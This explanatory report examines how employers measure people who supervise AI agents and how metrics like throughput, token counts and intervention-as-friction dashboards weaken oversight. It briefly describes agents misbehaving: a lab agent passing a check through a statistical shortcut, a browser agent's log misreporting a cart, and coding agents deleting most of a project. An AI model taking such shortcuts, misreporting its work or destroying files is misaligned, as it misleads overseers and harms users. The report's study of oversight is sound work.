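# How the performance of people who supervise AI agents is measured, and what the measures do to their oversight

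## What does a supervisor of AI agents do, and what can be measured about it?

Companies increasingly let AI systems do work on their own, such as answering customers, processing insurance claims, editing code, and booking freight. These systems make mistakes, so companies assign people to approve what the systems propose, watch them work, or check the results afterwards. An employer who wants to know whether those people do their jobs well has to pick something to count, such as cases cleared per hour, errors caught, or how often the person overrules the AI. The choice matters because people tend to do more of what their employer counts, and careful checking is slow and mostly invisible. Few studies have tested pay or targets on people who supervise AI agents. Much of the evidence on incentives comes from older kinds of automation and from human work that involves no AI.

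### Agents and the people who supervise them

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out actions through software tools, whereas a plain chatbot only answers questions. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes the agent's work as a loop in which it plans how to make progress on a task, acts with whatever tools it has, observes what happened, and repeats. The loop lets an agent try something else when its first attempt fails, but it also means that nobody can list in advance everything the agent will do.

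A supervisor is a person an organisation assigns to approve, monitor or audit what an AI agent does. Agents differ in how much they may do alone. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) describes a range from recommending an action, to taking reversible actions once a person approves, to changing things directly.

*The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report by Passi and Singh from the research institute Data & Society, sorts the supervisor's work by when it happens. Before the agent starts, the supervisor can limit which folders it may open and how much computing time it may use, and can require permission for certain actions. Passi and Singh call this steering, a term that also covers guidance such as revising the agent's plan or breaking a big task into small ones.

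While the agent works, the supervisor monitors its actions in real time and stops it if it goes wrong. When the agent has to pause, the supervisor approves or rejects the steps it proposes, assuming the supervisor has the authority to reject them.

After the agent finishes, the supervisor does post-hoc auditing, which means going through the output and the record of actions to work out whether the agent did the job properly. This can involve a lot of reading. Passi and Singh describe a test of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, on a trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The answer was two city names, but the agents exchanged 90 messages to reach it, and the log ran to 7,230 words.

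Supervisors do not spread their effort evenly over the three. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu of Microsoft interviewed 17 software developers in the summer of 2025, 12 of them also at Microsoft. The developers rarely watched their agents in real time. They talked mostly about reviewing code afterwards, and how closely they did so varied widely. One developer read and approved every line, while another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. The sample was small and made up of heavy users, and agents have improved a great deal since then, so the interviews are better evidence of what the work consists of than of how common each habit is.

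*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed agent systems, 74% of which relied mainly on human evaluation. But when agents produce a lot of activity, people may review only a small share of it. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), automated monitors at the AI developer Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, and people review about 50 of them.

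Approval is the easiest of these activities to measure, because every decision is recorded with a time and a yes or no. Audits leave similar records. Steering is much harder to score, because the benefit of a well-chosen limit is that errors don't happen.

### What an employer can count

Throughput metrics, such as reviews per hour or cases cleared per shift, measure how much a supervisor processes or how fast. Outcome metrics measure results, such as errors caught, errors that got through, and harm that followed. Process metrics measure how the supervisor checked the work, for instance which evidence they opened before approving it or whether they ran a test of their own.

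Real lists of metrics mix all of these. Reid and colleagues recommend that organisations track approvals per hour, the age of the approval queue, the time a reviewer spends on each item, how often reviewers escalate or override, and how many planted errors (known mistakes put into the queue to test the supervisor) they detect. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) asks for much the same evidence, including approval times, edit and rejection rates, and a quality check on a sample of reviews. It warns that if people approve as a formality, the agent is more autonomous in practice than it is under the company's policy.

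Two items on these lists are easy to misclassify. Time per item, averaged over a day, is the inverse of throughput. It becomes a process metric only when the employer looks at it case by case, alongside what the supervisor opened. An override is a supervisor's decision to reject, change or stop what the AI proposed or did. An override rate counts these decisions whether or not they were right, so it doesn't measure results.

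One experiment shows that different kinds of measure can give very different results. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, meaning that it passed the checks that came with the task but broke a less obvious requirement. The researchers compared how well people thought they had checked the code, what checking they visibly did, and whether they fixed the defect.

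Participants fixed the defect in only 28 (39%) of the 71 silent-defect tasks with a recorded outcome, although they did at least one check beyond the compulsory one in 65 of them. Many of the extra checks were generic, such as rerunning the example supplied with the task, and could not have exposed the problem. In 79% of the tasks where participants missed the defect, they rated their confidence in the result as 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of that difference is presumably the time it took to repair the defect.

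So a simple count of checks would have missed most of what went wrong here. A process metric that recorded whether a check could have revealed the defect did much better, but the researchers could build it only because they knew what the defect was.

### The four results of a review

The agent's action is either right or wrong, and the supervisor either approves it or doesn't, which gives four possible results. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) analyses oversight this way using signal detection theory, a psychological theory of how people pick out a signal from noise. The theory's names for the four results are confusing here (a "correct rejection" is when the supervisor rightly *approves* an action), so plainer names are better.

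Suppose an agent proposes 500 actions a day, of which 10 (2%) are wrong. Supervisor A spends 10 seconds on each action and approves them all. Supervisor B spends 60 seconds on each, catches 8 of the errors, and rejects 5 actions that were fine.

| Result | Agent's action | Supervisor's decision | Supervisor A | Supervisor B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caught error | wrong | reject | 0 | 8 |
| Escaped error | wrong | approve | 10 | 2 |
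| Correct approval | right | approve | 490 | 485 |
| False rejection | right | reject | 0 | 5 |

The catch rate, which is the share of the agent's errors that the supervisor detects, is 0% for A and 80% for B. A finishes in 83 minutes, six times as fast as B, who takes 8.3 hours. A approves 100% of the actions and B approves 97.4%. Of the actions each approved, 98.0% were correct for A and 99.6% for B. A manager whose dashboard showed only speed, approval rate and the accuracy of approved actions would see two people whose quality differs by a point or two, with B much slower.

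The percentages nearly match because errors are rare. Almost all of A's 98.0% comes from the agent's own accuracy, and a supervisor who approved every action would have scored the same. Error rates show the difference a little more clearly. A lets through 20 wrong actions per thousand approved, and B about 4.

The numbers are invented, but the pace is plausible. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which experts checked an AI system's grading of student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or under 15 seconds each. Many still tried to check every answer, and found it frustrating and ineffective.

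Why bother with the false rejections? Because an employer who counts only caught errors can get a perfect score out of a supervisor who rejects everything. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) makes this point about tests of how well people work with AI, and recommends putting true but surprising statements next to the errors, so that blanket suspicion costs the candidate something. The standard way to combine the two sides is a sensitivity score,

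$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F),$$

where $H$ is the catch rate, $F$ is the share of correct actions the supervisor rejects, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. A supervisor who rejects at random scores zero. B has $H = 0.80$ and $F = 5/490$, or about 1%, which gives a $d'$ of about 3.2.

The formula gives no usable score for A, because both rates are exactly zero and $\Phi^{-1}(0)$ is infinite. The usual correction adds half a case to each count of rejections and one to each total. With only 10 wrong actions and 490 right ones, this raises A's catch rate far more than A's false rejection rate, so A gets a $d'$ of about 1.4 without having looked at any of the actions. The score works well in an experiment with plenty of errors, but it can mislead badly when applied to one day's approval queue.

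Which supervisor is better depends on what the errors would do, because oversight quality means the catch rate and the false rejections taken together, weighted by the harm each mistake causes. Compared with A, B stops 8 more errors but blocks 5 good actions and takes nearly seven more hours. If each error sends a customer the wrong five-dollar coupon, A's way of working is arguably the sensible one, but if one of the ten errors would delete a live database, B's blocked actions and extra hours are minor by comparison. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) similarly judges oversight by whether it makes harm from the system less likely and less severe.

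Two terms from the study of automation describe the ways A might have gone wrong. Automation bias is following or relying on an automated system instead of checking other available evidence. Complacency is checking an automated system less than its real reliability and the stakes warrant. By that definition, A is complacent about the database but perhaps not about the coupons. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) points out that the EU's AI Act uses "automation bias" more loosely, for overtrust in AI outputs generally. Passi and Singh partly explain why people stop checking when they argue that highly reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones.

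### Why the catch rate is hard to see

No real employer has the column in the table above that states whether each action was right. Software automatically logs the time and the decision, but not whether the action was right. A's manager sees 500 approvals, and the 10 errors among them look just like the 490 correct ones until somebody complains. A dashboard could only estimate the 98.0% and 99.6% from complaints or reversed transactions, and because some errors never come to light, both supervisors would look better than they are.

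Someone therefore has to find out which actions were wrong. Rechecking a few is not enough, because a random sample of 50 of A's 500 approvals has about a one-in-three chance of containing none of the ten errors. Dissanayake and colleagues could report a catch rate because they had planted the defects themselves. Reid and colleagues suggest that organisations do the same. Alternatively, they suggest having people judge past cases again, with enough time and resources, and comparing those verdicts with what supervisors catch at their normal workload. This second method still counts a wrong action as correct if the careful reviewers also miss the error.

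It also matters whether the reviewers look at the agent's steps or only its output. Passi and Singh describe an agent that a biology laboratory asked to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The correct method was to compute averages for each fly and then average across the group. The agent instead used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be close to the group average, so the final numbers fell within the permitted range and the run passed. The team saw the shortcut only when they went through the agent's steps. Anyone scoring the output alone would have recorded the approval as correct. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues more generally that people cannot reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs, and that supervision has to happen while the agent is working.

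Sometimes it is unclear what counts as an error. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a large technology firm use an agent that operates a web browser. Some mistakes were clear. One participant, ordering food, believed the agent's log when it listed three items in the cart, but the cart held two. Participants' idea of a correct result also changed as they worked, and the researchers had to adjust their scoring to match. For example, one participant noticed an error in a list of recipes and decided it was acceptable. Fairness is even harder to judge because, as Langer, Lazar and Baum note, it has several definitions that no system can satisfy all at once. Two competent auditors could therefore review the same rejected loan application and disagree about whether the supervisor had let an error through.

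## How are these supervisors measured at work today?

Employers cannot see directly which of an agent's actions were wrong, so they count other things. The best-documented case is software, where a developer hands a task to a coding agent and checks the result. Software companies have mostly counted how much code these developers finish and how much AI they use. None of the company measures below is a catch rate, and managers probably never intended most of them to measure supervision. These supervisors are still called developers, and their managers judge them by their output, which now includes their agents' output.

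### Counting merged code

Developers usually submit their work as a pull request, a bundle of proposed changes that somebody reviews and then merges into the shared code. Merged changes are easy to count, but the count goes up both when agents write more and when reviewers look less. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites a field study at Microsoft in which developers who adopted coding agents went on to merge more pull requests. It also cites a study which found that people merged AI-co-authored pull requests faster than purely human ones and left fewer recorded comments and reviews on them. Perhaps the AI's changes were simpler, or perhaps people checked them less; we can't tell which from the number of merges.

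In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. According to the website The State of AI, the company added that lines of code measure quantity and not quality, and called the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". When Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff, their median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with its Mythos Preview model as without AI.

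In October, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) looked at the company's workforce in more detail. A Korean summary of the report, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), gives a fivefold rise in commits (saved sets of code changes) per engineer since December 2025. It also reports that people deleted or reverted agent-written code no more often than human-written code, a measure closer to quality than the number of commits.

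The revert rate, the share of committed code that colleagues later undo, is a rough outcome metric for escaped errors. It misses errors that nobody has noticed yet. The same rate also means more errors when there is more code. If each engineer commits five times as much code and the revert rate doesn't change, colleagues revert five times as much.

These figures describe the whole company, and Anthropic could publish them without rating any individual by them. But individual employees still feel some of the pressure. *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), a Fortune article about the October report, quotes an employee who described an "eternal pressure" to move as fast as possible and use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for everything.

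### Counting AI use

Other companies counted AI use, usually in tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write and that providers charge for. According to 龙, in *Meta宣布调整AI绩效考核标准，“刷Token”行为被明确否定*, which relays reporting by The Information, Meta required engineers to use AI tools and included token use among the hundreds of measures in its performance management system. Some employees concluded that a high token count would earn them a good rating and wasted tokens to get one, a practice that became known as "tokenmaxxing".

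A Meta employee built a ranking of token use that covered more than 85,000 colleagues and listed the top 250. *当Token成为绩效，员工被赶进新赛马场* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 虎嗅网, reports that the ranking recorded over 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. The top user accounted for about 281 billion, worth about $1.4 million at list prices. Nobody could have read more than a small fraction of those tokens. The ranking closed two days after it became public.

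In early September 2026, two Meta executives told engineers in a memo that the company "will not use AI adoption dashboards or token counts to evaluate impact". WIRED confirmed the change with three employees who had received the memo, according to Cornelißen (2026), *Meta streicht den Tokenzähler aus der Bewertung*. Managers are now supposed to look at output quality, speed, and the complexity and scope of the problems an engineer takes on. The executives also wrote that agents assist with 93% of Meta's code changes, so nearly every engineer there presumably checks an agent's work at least some of the time.

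How much the old counts affected anyone's career is in dispute. A Meta spokesperson told WIRED that the company had always judged people by their contributions and had never used labels such as "AI Native" in performance reviews, though Cornelißen reports that some employees disagree. 虎嗅网 reports that 26 employees are suing Meta. They allege that it counted token use and AI activity when it chose whom to lay off in May 2026, and that it kept counting while people were on sick or maternity leave.

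Amazon ranked staff by their activity on its AI platform, but shut the ranking down after staff found that they could climb it by running pointless tasks. In October 2026 the company revised its guideline for software engineers. Tech Times UK's *Amazon Warns Engineers Against 'Tokenmaxxing' as AI Usage Targets Risk Backfiring* (2026) reports that Amazon told them to judge AI by its effect on customers and the business, and warned that usage targets can drive up costs. Amazon is still keeping its AI metrics while admitting that they are flawed, according to Tilo's *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* (2026).

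A token target could weaken checking or strengthen it. A developer can raise the token count by running more agents at once, which leaves less time to check each one, or by having a second agent review the first one's code, which might catch some errors. A manager who sees only the total can't tell which the developer did. Meta's new criteria are better in this respect because they include quality, but they also include speed, which is much easier to see.

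### What developers do with permission requests

Many coding agents ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. To study how developers respond, Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and used the interviews to write a survey. Of the 115 people whose answers they analysed, 107 went on to the questions about permissions.

Only 51 of the 107 respondents (48%) said they read permission requests carefully, while 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved them by default. Respondents could choose more than one answer. A third said they had become less careful over time, and 42% said they sometimes cut short or skipped the agent's reasoning because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information.

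The interviews help explain why. One developer found careful reading exhausting. Another complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of using a fast tool. A third worried about permissions at first, but the requests kept looking alike and "after that, I stopped caring".

Two interviewees also described checking less when they were short of time. One had three hours to deliver something and decided "I'm not going to read anything", then tested the result and shipped it because it worked. The other often approved requests without much thought when rushing to finish. Testing is better than not checking at all, but it can miss silent defects like those Dissanayake and colleagues planted.

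Some of the skimming is reasonable. Among the 107 respondents, 77% gave more attention to requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 31% were more careful at work than on personal projects. A developer who quickly approves a request to read a file but studies a request to delete one is putting effort where a mistake would do the most harm. An employer who scored everyone on average time per request would miss this.

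Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 93% of permission prompts, according to a figure cited by Salerno and colleagues. They argue that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or delivery pressure, and that tool makers shouldn't treat it as evidence of what people want. Employers should be equally wary of treating a high approval rate as evidence that the agent's requests were fine.

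The study is limited because its participants were volunteers, many recruited through the researchers' contacts and social media, and they described their own behaviour. They may well have overstated how carefully they read. The researchers also studied how developers decide, not how employers appraise them, so we can't tell whether that three-hour deadline came from a performance rating or just an impatient customer.

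### When approval becomes automatic

Some users stop answering requests altogether. Many coding agents have a setting, nicknamed "YOLO mode", that lets them act without asking. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the risk with 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing access to files. Most came from GitHub, where developers report software faults. The researchers labelled the causes with the help of an agent, whose output they reviewed by hand.

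User review played a part in 105 of the 290 reports (36%). In 80 of them, the user had let the agent proceed automatically, and in 31, the approval prompt gave too little information for a real decision; some reports had both problems. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a prompt to run a file called setup.py. The request looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the file to run, so even someone who reads the prompt carefully could approve something harmful.

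These reports often had several causes, so the users don't bear all the blame. The AI model contributed to 168 of them, and the harness, the software that carries out the model's commands and is supposed to restrain it, contributed to 218. Users who turned on automatic approval did so to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. One user switched off delete protection so that the agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

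Among the reports that stated whether the user could recover, 40% described permanent loss, total or partial. Only 158 of the 290 reports describe confirmed harm, while 49 demonstrate an attack and 83 point out a weakness. The reports also don't show how dangerous automatic approval is, because people don't file reports when an unattended agent works properly. Estimating the risk would require knowing how many sessions ran on automatic approval without trouble.

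Automatic approval also removes data that a supervisor's metrics depend on, because there are no decisions to time or rejections to count. If the employer measures only finished tasks, a developer in YOLO mode looks faster than a colleague who reads the prompts, at least until something goes wrong. Zhong and colleagues didn't study employers, so we don't know whether targets pushed any of the 80 users towards automatic approval.

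### How much checking there is to do

Estimates of the time people spend checking AI's work are rougher than they first appear. Glean, a company that sells workplace AI, surveyed 6,000 full-time workers in the US, the UK and Australia between December 2025 and January 2026. Glean's *Workers Say AI Saves 11 Hours a Week* (2026) reports that they spend 6.4 hours a week on "botsitting", or 37% of their time with AI. Botsitting includes checking, but also giving the AI background information, debugging, cleaning up its work, and switching between tools. Checking alone must take less time, and the release gives no separate figure for it.

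In the same survey, 69% of AI users said they had handed over AI-generated work that they hadn't verified, didn't fully understand or couldn't confidently stand behind. Glean has a commercial interest in these results, because it blames much of the wasted effort on AI tools that lack company information and sells a product that supplies it. The workers also estimated their own hours, and most were probably using AI as an assistant rather than supervising agents in the sense used here.

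In Glean's survey, 84% of workers at the companies Glean calls transformative said their employer formally rewards AI skills, compared with 48% elsewhere. It is unclear whether those skills include catching the AI's mistakes.

Anthropic's October report comes from a company where agents do much more of the work. By August 2026, the agents that employees ran interactively were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical employees would need about half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Wilmers and colleagues describe employees turning to "meta-work", which includes monitoring agents and building tools to see what the agents are doing. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the share of interactive sessions devoted to meta-work rose from 10% to 22%.

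The report's most quoted figure is that agents spent about 80% of elapsed session time waiting for a person. An agent also waits while its supervisor is in a meeting, asleep, or busy with another agent, so the figure doesn't measure how much time people spent checking. One employee described the experience as "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention".

Wilmers and colleagues call human attention the bottleneck, which fairly describes the delay. Hochstein (2026) notes in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that the report never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. If a company made waiting time a target, it could be a poor one, because the quickest way for a supervisor to cut it would be to answer without reading. More staff or fewer requests that need an answer would also cut waiting time, but a supervisor usually controls neither.

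### Dashboards that count intervention as friction

Companies also keep dashboards for the agents themselves, and supervisors' decisions feed into them. In *The KPIs that actually matter for production AI agents*, Fateh and Liu (2026) list key performance indicators (KPIs), the numbers that managers track, for Google Cloud customers. One is "output friction", how often a person has to take over a task that the agent started. Another is the acceptance rate, the share of outputs that people accept without significant edits. A third is time-to-verify, the time between the agent finishing and a person approving.

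These measures can be calculated for the two invented supervisors from the previous section, who each reviewed the same 500 actions, 10 of them wrong. The figures assume that each review starts as soon as the agent finishes and that every rejection counts as an intervention.

| Measure | Better result on the dashboard | Supervisor A | Supervisor B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | higher | 100% | 97.4% |
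| Intervention rate | lower | 0% | 2.6% |
| Time-to-verify | shorter | 10 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Errors caught | not included | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

The same agent appears in both columns, but it looks better under A, who caught no errors. Eight of B's 13 interventions stopped real errors, but the dashboard records all 13 as friction.

These measures make sense for judging an agent. If people constantly have to take over, the agent isn't saving much work, and Fateh and Liu reasonably suggest giving it a less independent role. They don't propose scoring supervisors this way. But the measures become a problem when a supervisor knows that a manager wants the agent's numbers to improve. Stopping the agent counts against the project immediately, while the harm this prevents isn't recorded anywhere, so a supervisor who is unsure has a reason to let the agent continue.

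A low intervention rate isn't reliable evidence that things are going well. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic data on Claude Code in which new users interrupted about 5% of work steps and experienced users about 9%. Anthropic attributes the difference to new users approving each step in advance, which leaves them less need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. The experienced users would look worse on a dashboard that counted interruptions as friction. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, by contrast, calls for rejection rates as evidence that approval hasn't become a formality, so a rate close to zero would be worrying.

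Fateh and Liu report that Google's documentation team used an agent to draft fixes for errors in its documents. When a technical writer owned the error and the agent assisted, the writer verified the fix quickly. When the agent owned it, people weren't sure who was supposed to verify the fix, and the work took longer despite the automation. The team went back to treating the agent as a collaborator. This suggests that naming a responsible person matters, though the team judged the result by speed and gave no figures on whether the writers caught more mistakes.

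Other dashboards include almost nothing about the supervisor. Deloitte's *The measured leap* groups its example measures, such as token use, average handling time and how well the agent chooses its tools, under cost, speed, productivity, quality and trust. The measures that involve people are mainly feedback scores and usage figures, and none of the examples measures how well anyone oversees the agent. Two published frameworks aren't enough to show how common either approach is or what companies do with the numbers.

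### Customer service, insurance claims and driverless cars

In customer service, an agent typically answers the customer and escalates difficult cases to a person. Fateh and Liu describe tickets that the agent handles without escalation as a "direct, quantifiable cost reduction". By that accounting, each escalation is a lost saving, even when it stops the agent from giving a customer the wrong refund. But this is a score for the agent, and it doesn't show whether the company assesses the worker who takes over by tickets per hour, customer ratings, or how often the answer is right.

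There is little evidence on how even software developers are appraised. The accounts of Meta and Amazon describe what managers told engineers to aim for and how some engineers responded. They don't include completed appraisals or bonus formulas that would show whether anyone gained from catching an agent's error or lost out by missing one.

None of these accounts documents how insurance claims handlers, or the remote staff who help driverless cars when they get stuck, are appraised. Evidence about developers is a poor guide to either job. A developer can often revert a bad change the next morning, but a remote assistant who gives a car the wrong instruction may not be able to undo it.

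## Why do people stop checking a system that is usually right?

A third of the developers Salerno and colleagues surveyed said they had become less careful with permission requests over time. Psychologists found similar habits in pilots in the 1990s. Their experiments mostly used flight simulators and students, and later work on rare errors had people search images, so little of this evidence comes from AI agents. But the people in these studies also watched a system that was usually right, and checking it rarely turned anything up.

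### Omission errors and commission errors

An omission error happens when a person misses a problem because the automated system didn't flag it. A commission error happens when a person follows the system's wrong instruction or recommendation, either without checking other evidence or despite evidence that contradicts it.

If an agent reviews a company's invoices and fails to mention that one is a duplicate, a supervisor who relies on the agent's summary and misses the duplicate makes an omission error. If the agent instead proposes paying the duplicate, and the supervisor approves it even though the ledger lists the first payment, the supervisor makes a commission error. Both are escaped errors, but only the commission error leaves an approval in the log that an employer could later find and question.

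*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a well-known example of commission errors from a 1992 experiment by Mosier and colleagues. During a simulated engine fire, an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that wasn't burning. Other cockpit instruments contradicted the advice, but 75% of the pilots followed it. Only 25% made the same mistake with a traditional checklist.

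### A higher score with less watching

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment that measured both kinds of error. Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights of about eight minutes. They used a joystick to stay on a moving target while watching a set of gauges and a map. Over the eight flights, 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone, required them to press a button.

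Half of the students had an automated aid that announced events and gave instructions for responding to them. The researchers deliberately made it miss 6 of the 100 events and give a wrong instruction on 6 others, so it was 88% reliable overall. They warned the students that the aid could fail. They also told them that the gauges and map were always accurate, so a student who checked these could catch every failure.

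The aided students missed an average of 2.44 of the 6 events that the aid didn't flag, compared with 0.18 for students without the aid. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the 6 wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. Yet they did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100, compared with 83.68 for the unaided group.

| Events | Number | Correct with the aid | Correct without the aid |
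|---|---|---|---|
| Aid gave correct guidance | 88 | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Aid was silent or wrong | 12 | 5.64 | 11.83 |
| All events | 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Skitka reports the first row and the totals, and the middle row is the difference between them. People with the aid gave about 11 more correct responses on the events it handled well and about 6 fewer on the events it got wrong. An employer who looked only at the overall score would have ranked the less watchful group first.

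That ranking may be correct. If all 100 events matter equally, the aided group did the job better. But if each of the 12 failures matters twice as much as an ordinary event, the unaided group did better. The comparison is rough because Skitka counted any response to an unflagged event as noticing it, even a wrong one, which made unflagged events easier to get right.

The students underestimated the aid, guessing that it was right about 81% or 82% of the time, so overrating its accuracy doesn't explain why they trusted it too much. Students who agreed more strongly that it let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds. They answered these questions after the flights, so their answers may partly reflect how they had behaved. The aid didn't free up much effort for other work either, since the aided group tracked the target no better than the unaided group and found the experiment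 just as difficult.

### Reminders and a second person

An employer might simply tell people to check. Skitka tested this in a second experiment with 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Some were told that they could verify the aid's instructions, and others that they must. A third group was told to verify everything and was also taught about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. For half of the participants, the word "Verify" appeared on the screen with each instruction.

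None of these interventions had a significant effect on omission errors. The on-screen reminder, the second person and the order to verify made no significant difference to commission errors either, but the explanation of the errors reduced them. Students who received it still followed an average of 2.59 of the 6 wrong instructions, or more than two in five, compared with 3.84 after the ordinary training.

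The second person, called the "co-pilot", shared responsibility for monitoring but also had 75 multiplication problems to do. Assigning a second reviewer with nothing else to do might work better, although each reviewer might relax because the other is there.

In 2010, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the experiments on complacency and automation bias. They concluded that both affect experts as well as novices, and that neither a second crew member nor instructions to verify the system's output solved the problem. Research since then has mostly agreed about experts. In a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues, cited by Jovchevski and colleagues, wrong suggestions from a computer made radiologists of every experience level less accurate at reading mammograms. The less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow the system, but in an earlier study of pilots, the more experienced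 ones made more omission errors.

According to Jovchevski and colleagues, the 2010 review also found that bias tends to increase when an aid recommends a specific action rather than only helping with analysis. This is a problem for supervisors of AI agents, because requests for approval usually propose a specific action. Lighter workloads may not be enough to fix it, because a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera found automation bias even when people had only one task.

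Other remedies look more promising. Skitka's group found in a later experiment that people made fewer errors when they were held accountable for their accuracy. Training in which people experience the aid's failures also seems to work better than warning people about them.

### Rare errors are easier to miss

People can miss targets because they are rare, even without an automated aid. In 2005, Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search images for a target that only some of them contained. According to *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, people missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this increase in misses the prevalence effect.

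Researchers have since found the effect in searches of baggage scans, mammograms and skin lesions, and in spotting road hazards, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that it also affects trained radiologists and airport screeners. So a supervisor may miss a larger share of an agent's errors when the agent makes fewer of them.

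*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that when targets were rare, people needed much more evidence before they would say that one was present. Their sensitivity, or ability to tell targets from other things, didn't reliably change. Smaller studies reported larger shifts in how much evidence people needed, so the pooled estimate is probably too high, but the direction of the shift was consistent.

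Becoming less willing to report a target isn't always a mistake. A supervisor has to decide how strong the evidence of an error must be before rejecting an action. In signal detection theory, the threshold that keeps the total cost of mistakes lowest is

$$\beta = \frac{1-p}{p} \times \frac{C_{FR}}{C_{EE}},$$

where $p$ is the share of actions that are wrong, $C_{FR}$ is the cost of a false rejection, and $C_{EE}$ is the cost of an escaped error. The supervisor should reject an action when the evidence is at least $\beta$ times as likely to come from a wrong action as from a right one. If half the actions are wrong and both mistakes cost the same, $\beta$ is 1. If 2% are wrong, it is 49.

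Supervisor B in the invented example made 7 mistakes, missing 2 of the 10 errors and rejecting 5 good actions. If B had the same ability to tell right from wrong but used a threshold of 49, B would miss between 3 and 4 errors and reject only about 1 good action, for a total of about 5 mistakes. An employer who scored B on the share of correct decisions would therefore reward B for catching fewer errors. The threshold would come back down to 1 only if a missed error counted 49 times as much as a false rejection.

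Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every image whether they had been right. They attribute this to the feedback mostly confirming, when targets are rare, that there was nothing to find. An employer who confirms each correct approval as it happens might teach supervisors to expect no errors. Feedback after a whole block of images had no reliable effect, but all of that evidence came from a single publication.

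In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, an experiment with 60 people, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attributed most of the misses to lapses of attention rather than to the threshold. The two explanations call for different remedies, because raising the penalty for escaped errors may change a person's threshold without keeping their attention on the screen.

People's tendency to miss rare targets is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including forcing people to slow down and having two people search together. The only one that helped people find more of the rare targets was mixing in short bursts in which targets were common and people received feedback, but this also increased false alarms.

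In these experiments, people looked for objects in pictures. Reviewing an agent's code or a refund decision involves more reasoning, and the effect there could be much larger or smaller.

### When is it reasonable to check less?

The engineering psychologist Neville Moray objected to much of the talk about complacency because a missed failure doesn't prove that the person watching was complacent. Someone with several things to watch can't look at all of them at once, so a sensible plan is to look least often at whatever fails least often. Even a person who follows the best plan will miss some failures, because they happen between looks. To show complacency, a researcher would have to work out how often the person should have checked and find that they checked less.

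Parasuraman and Manzey accepted the point in their review. Complacency, they replied, has to be judged against a stated optimal rate of checking.

Skitka's first experiment holds up fairly well against this objection. The unaided students had the same gauges, map and joystick and caught nearly all of the six events, so it was clearly possible to watch closely enough. But the students had little at stake, and it may have been reasonable for them to decide that the aid was good enough for a course requirement.

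An employer can estimate roughly when careful review is worth the money. Suppose it takes 50 seconds longer than a glance and catches 80% of the errors a glance would miss. If the supervisor's time costs $30 an hour, the extra time costs about 42 cents per action. When 2% of actions are wrong, careful review is worth it if the average error costs more than about $26. If the agent improves until only 0.2% are wrong, that threshold rises to about $260. By this calculation, the employer should want less checking as the agent improves only if mistakes are cheap.

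It can make sense for a supervisor to check far less often than the company needs, because slow reviews count against the supervisor immediately, while an error they miss may never be traced back to them.

### Failing to look and failing to believe

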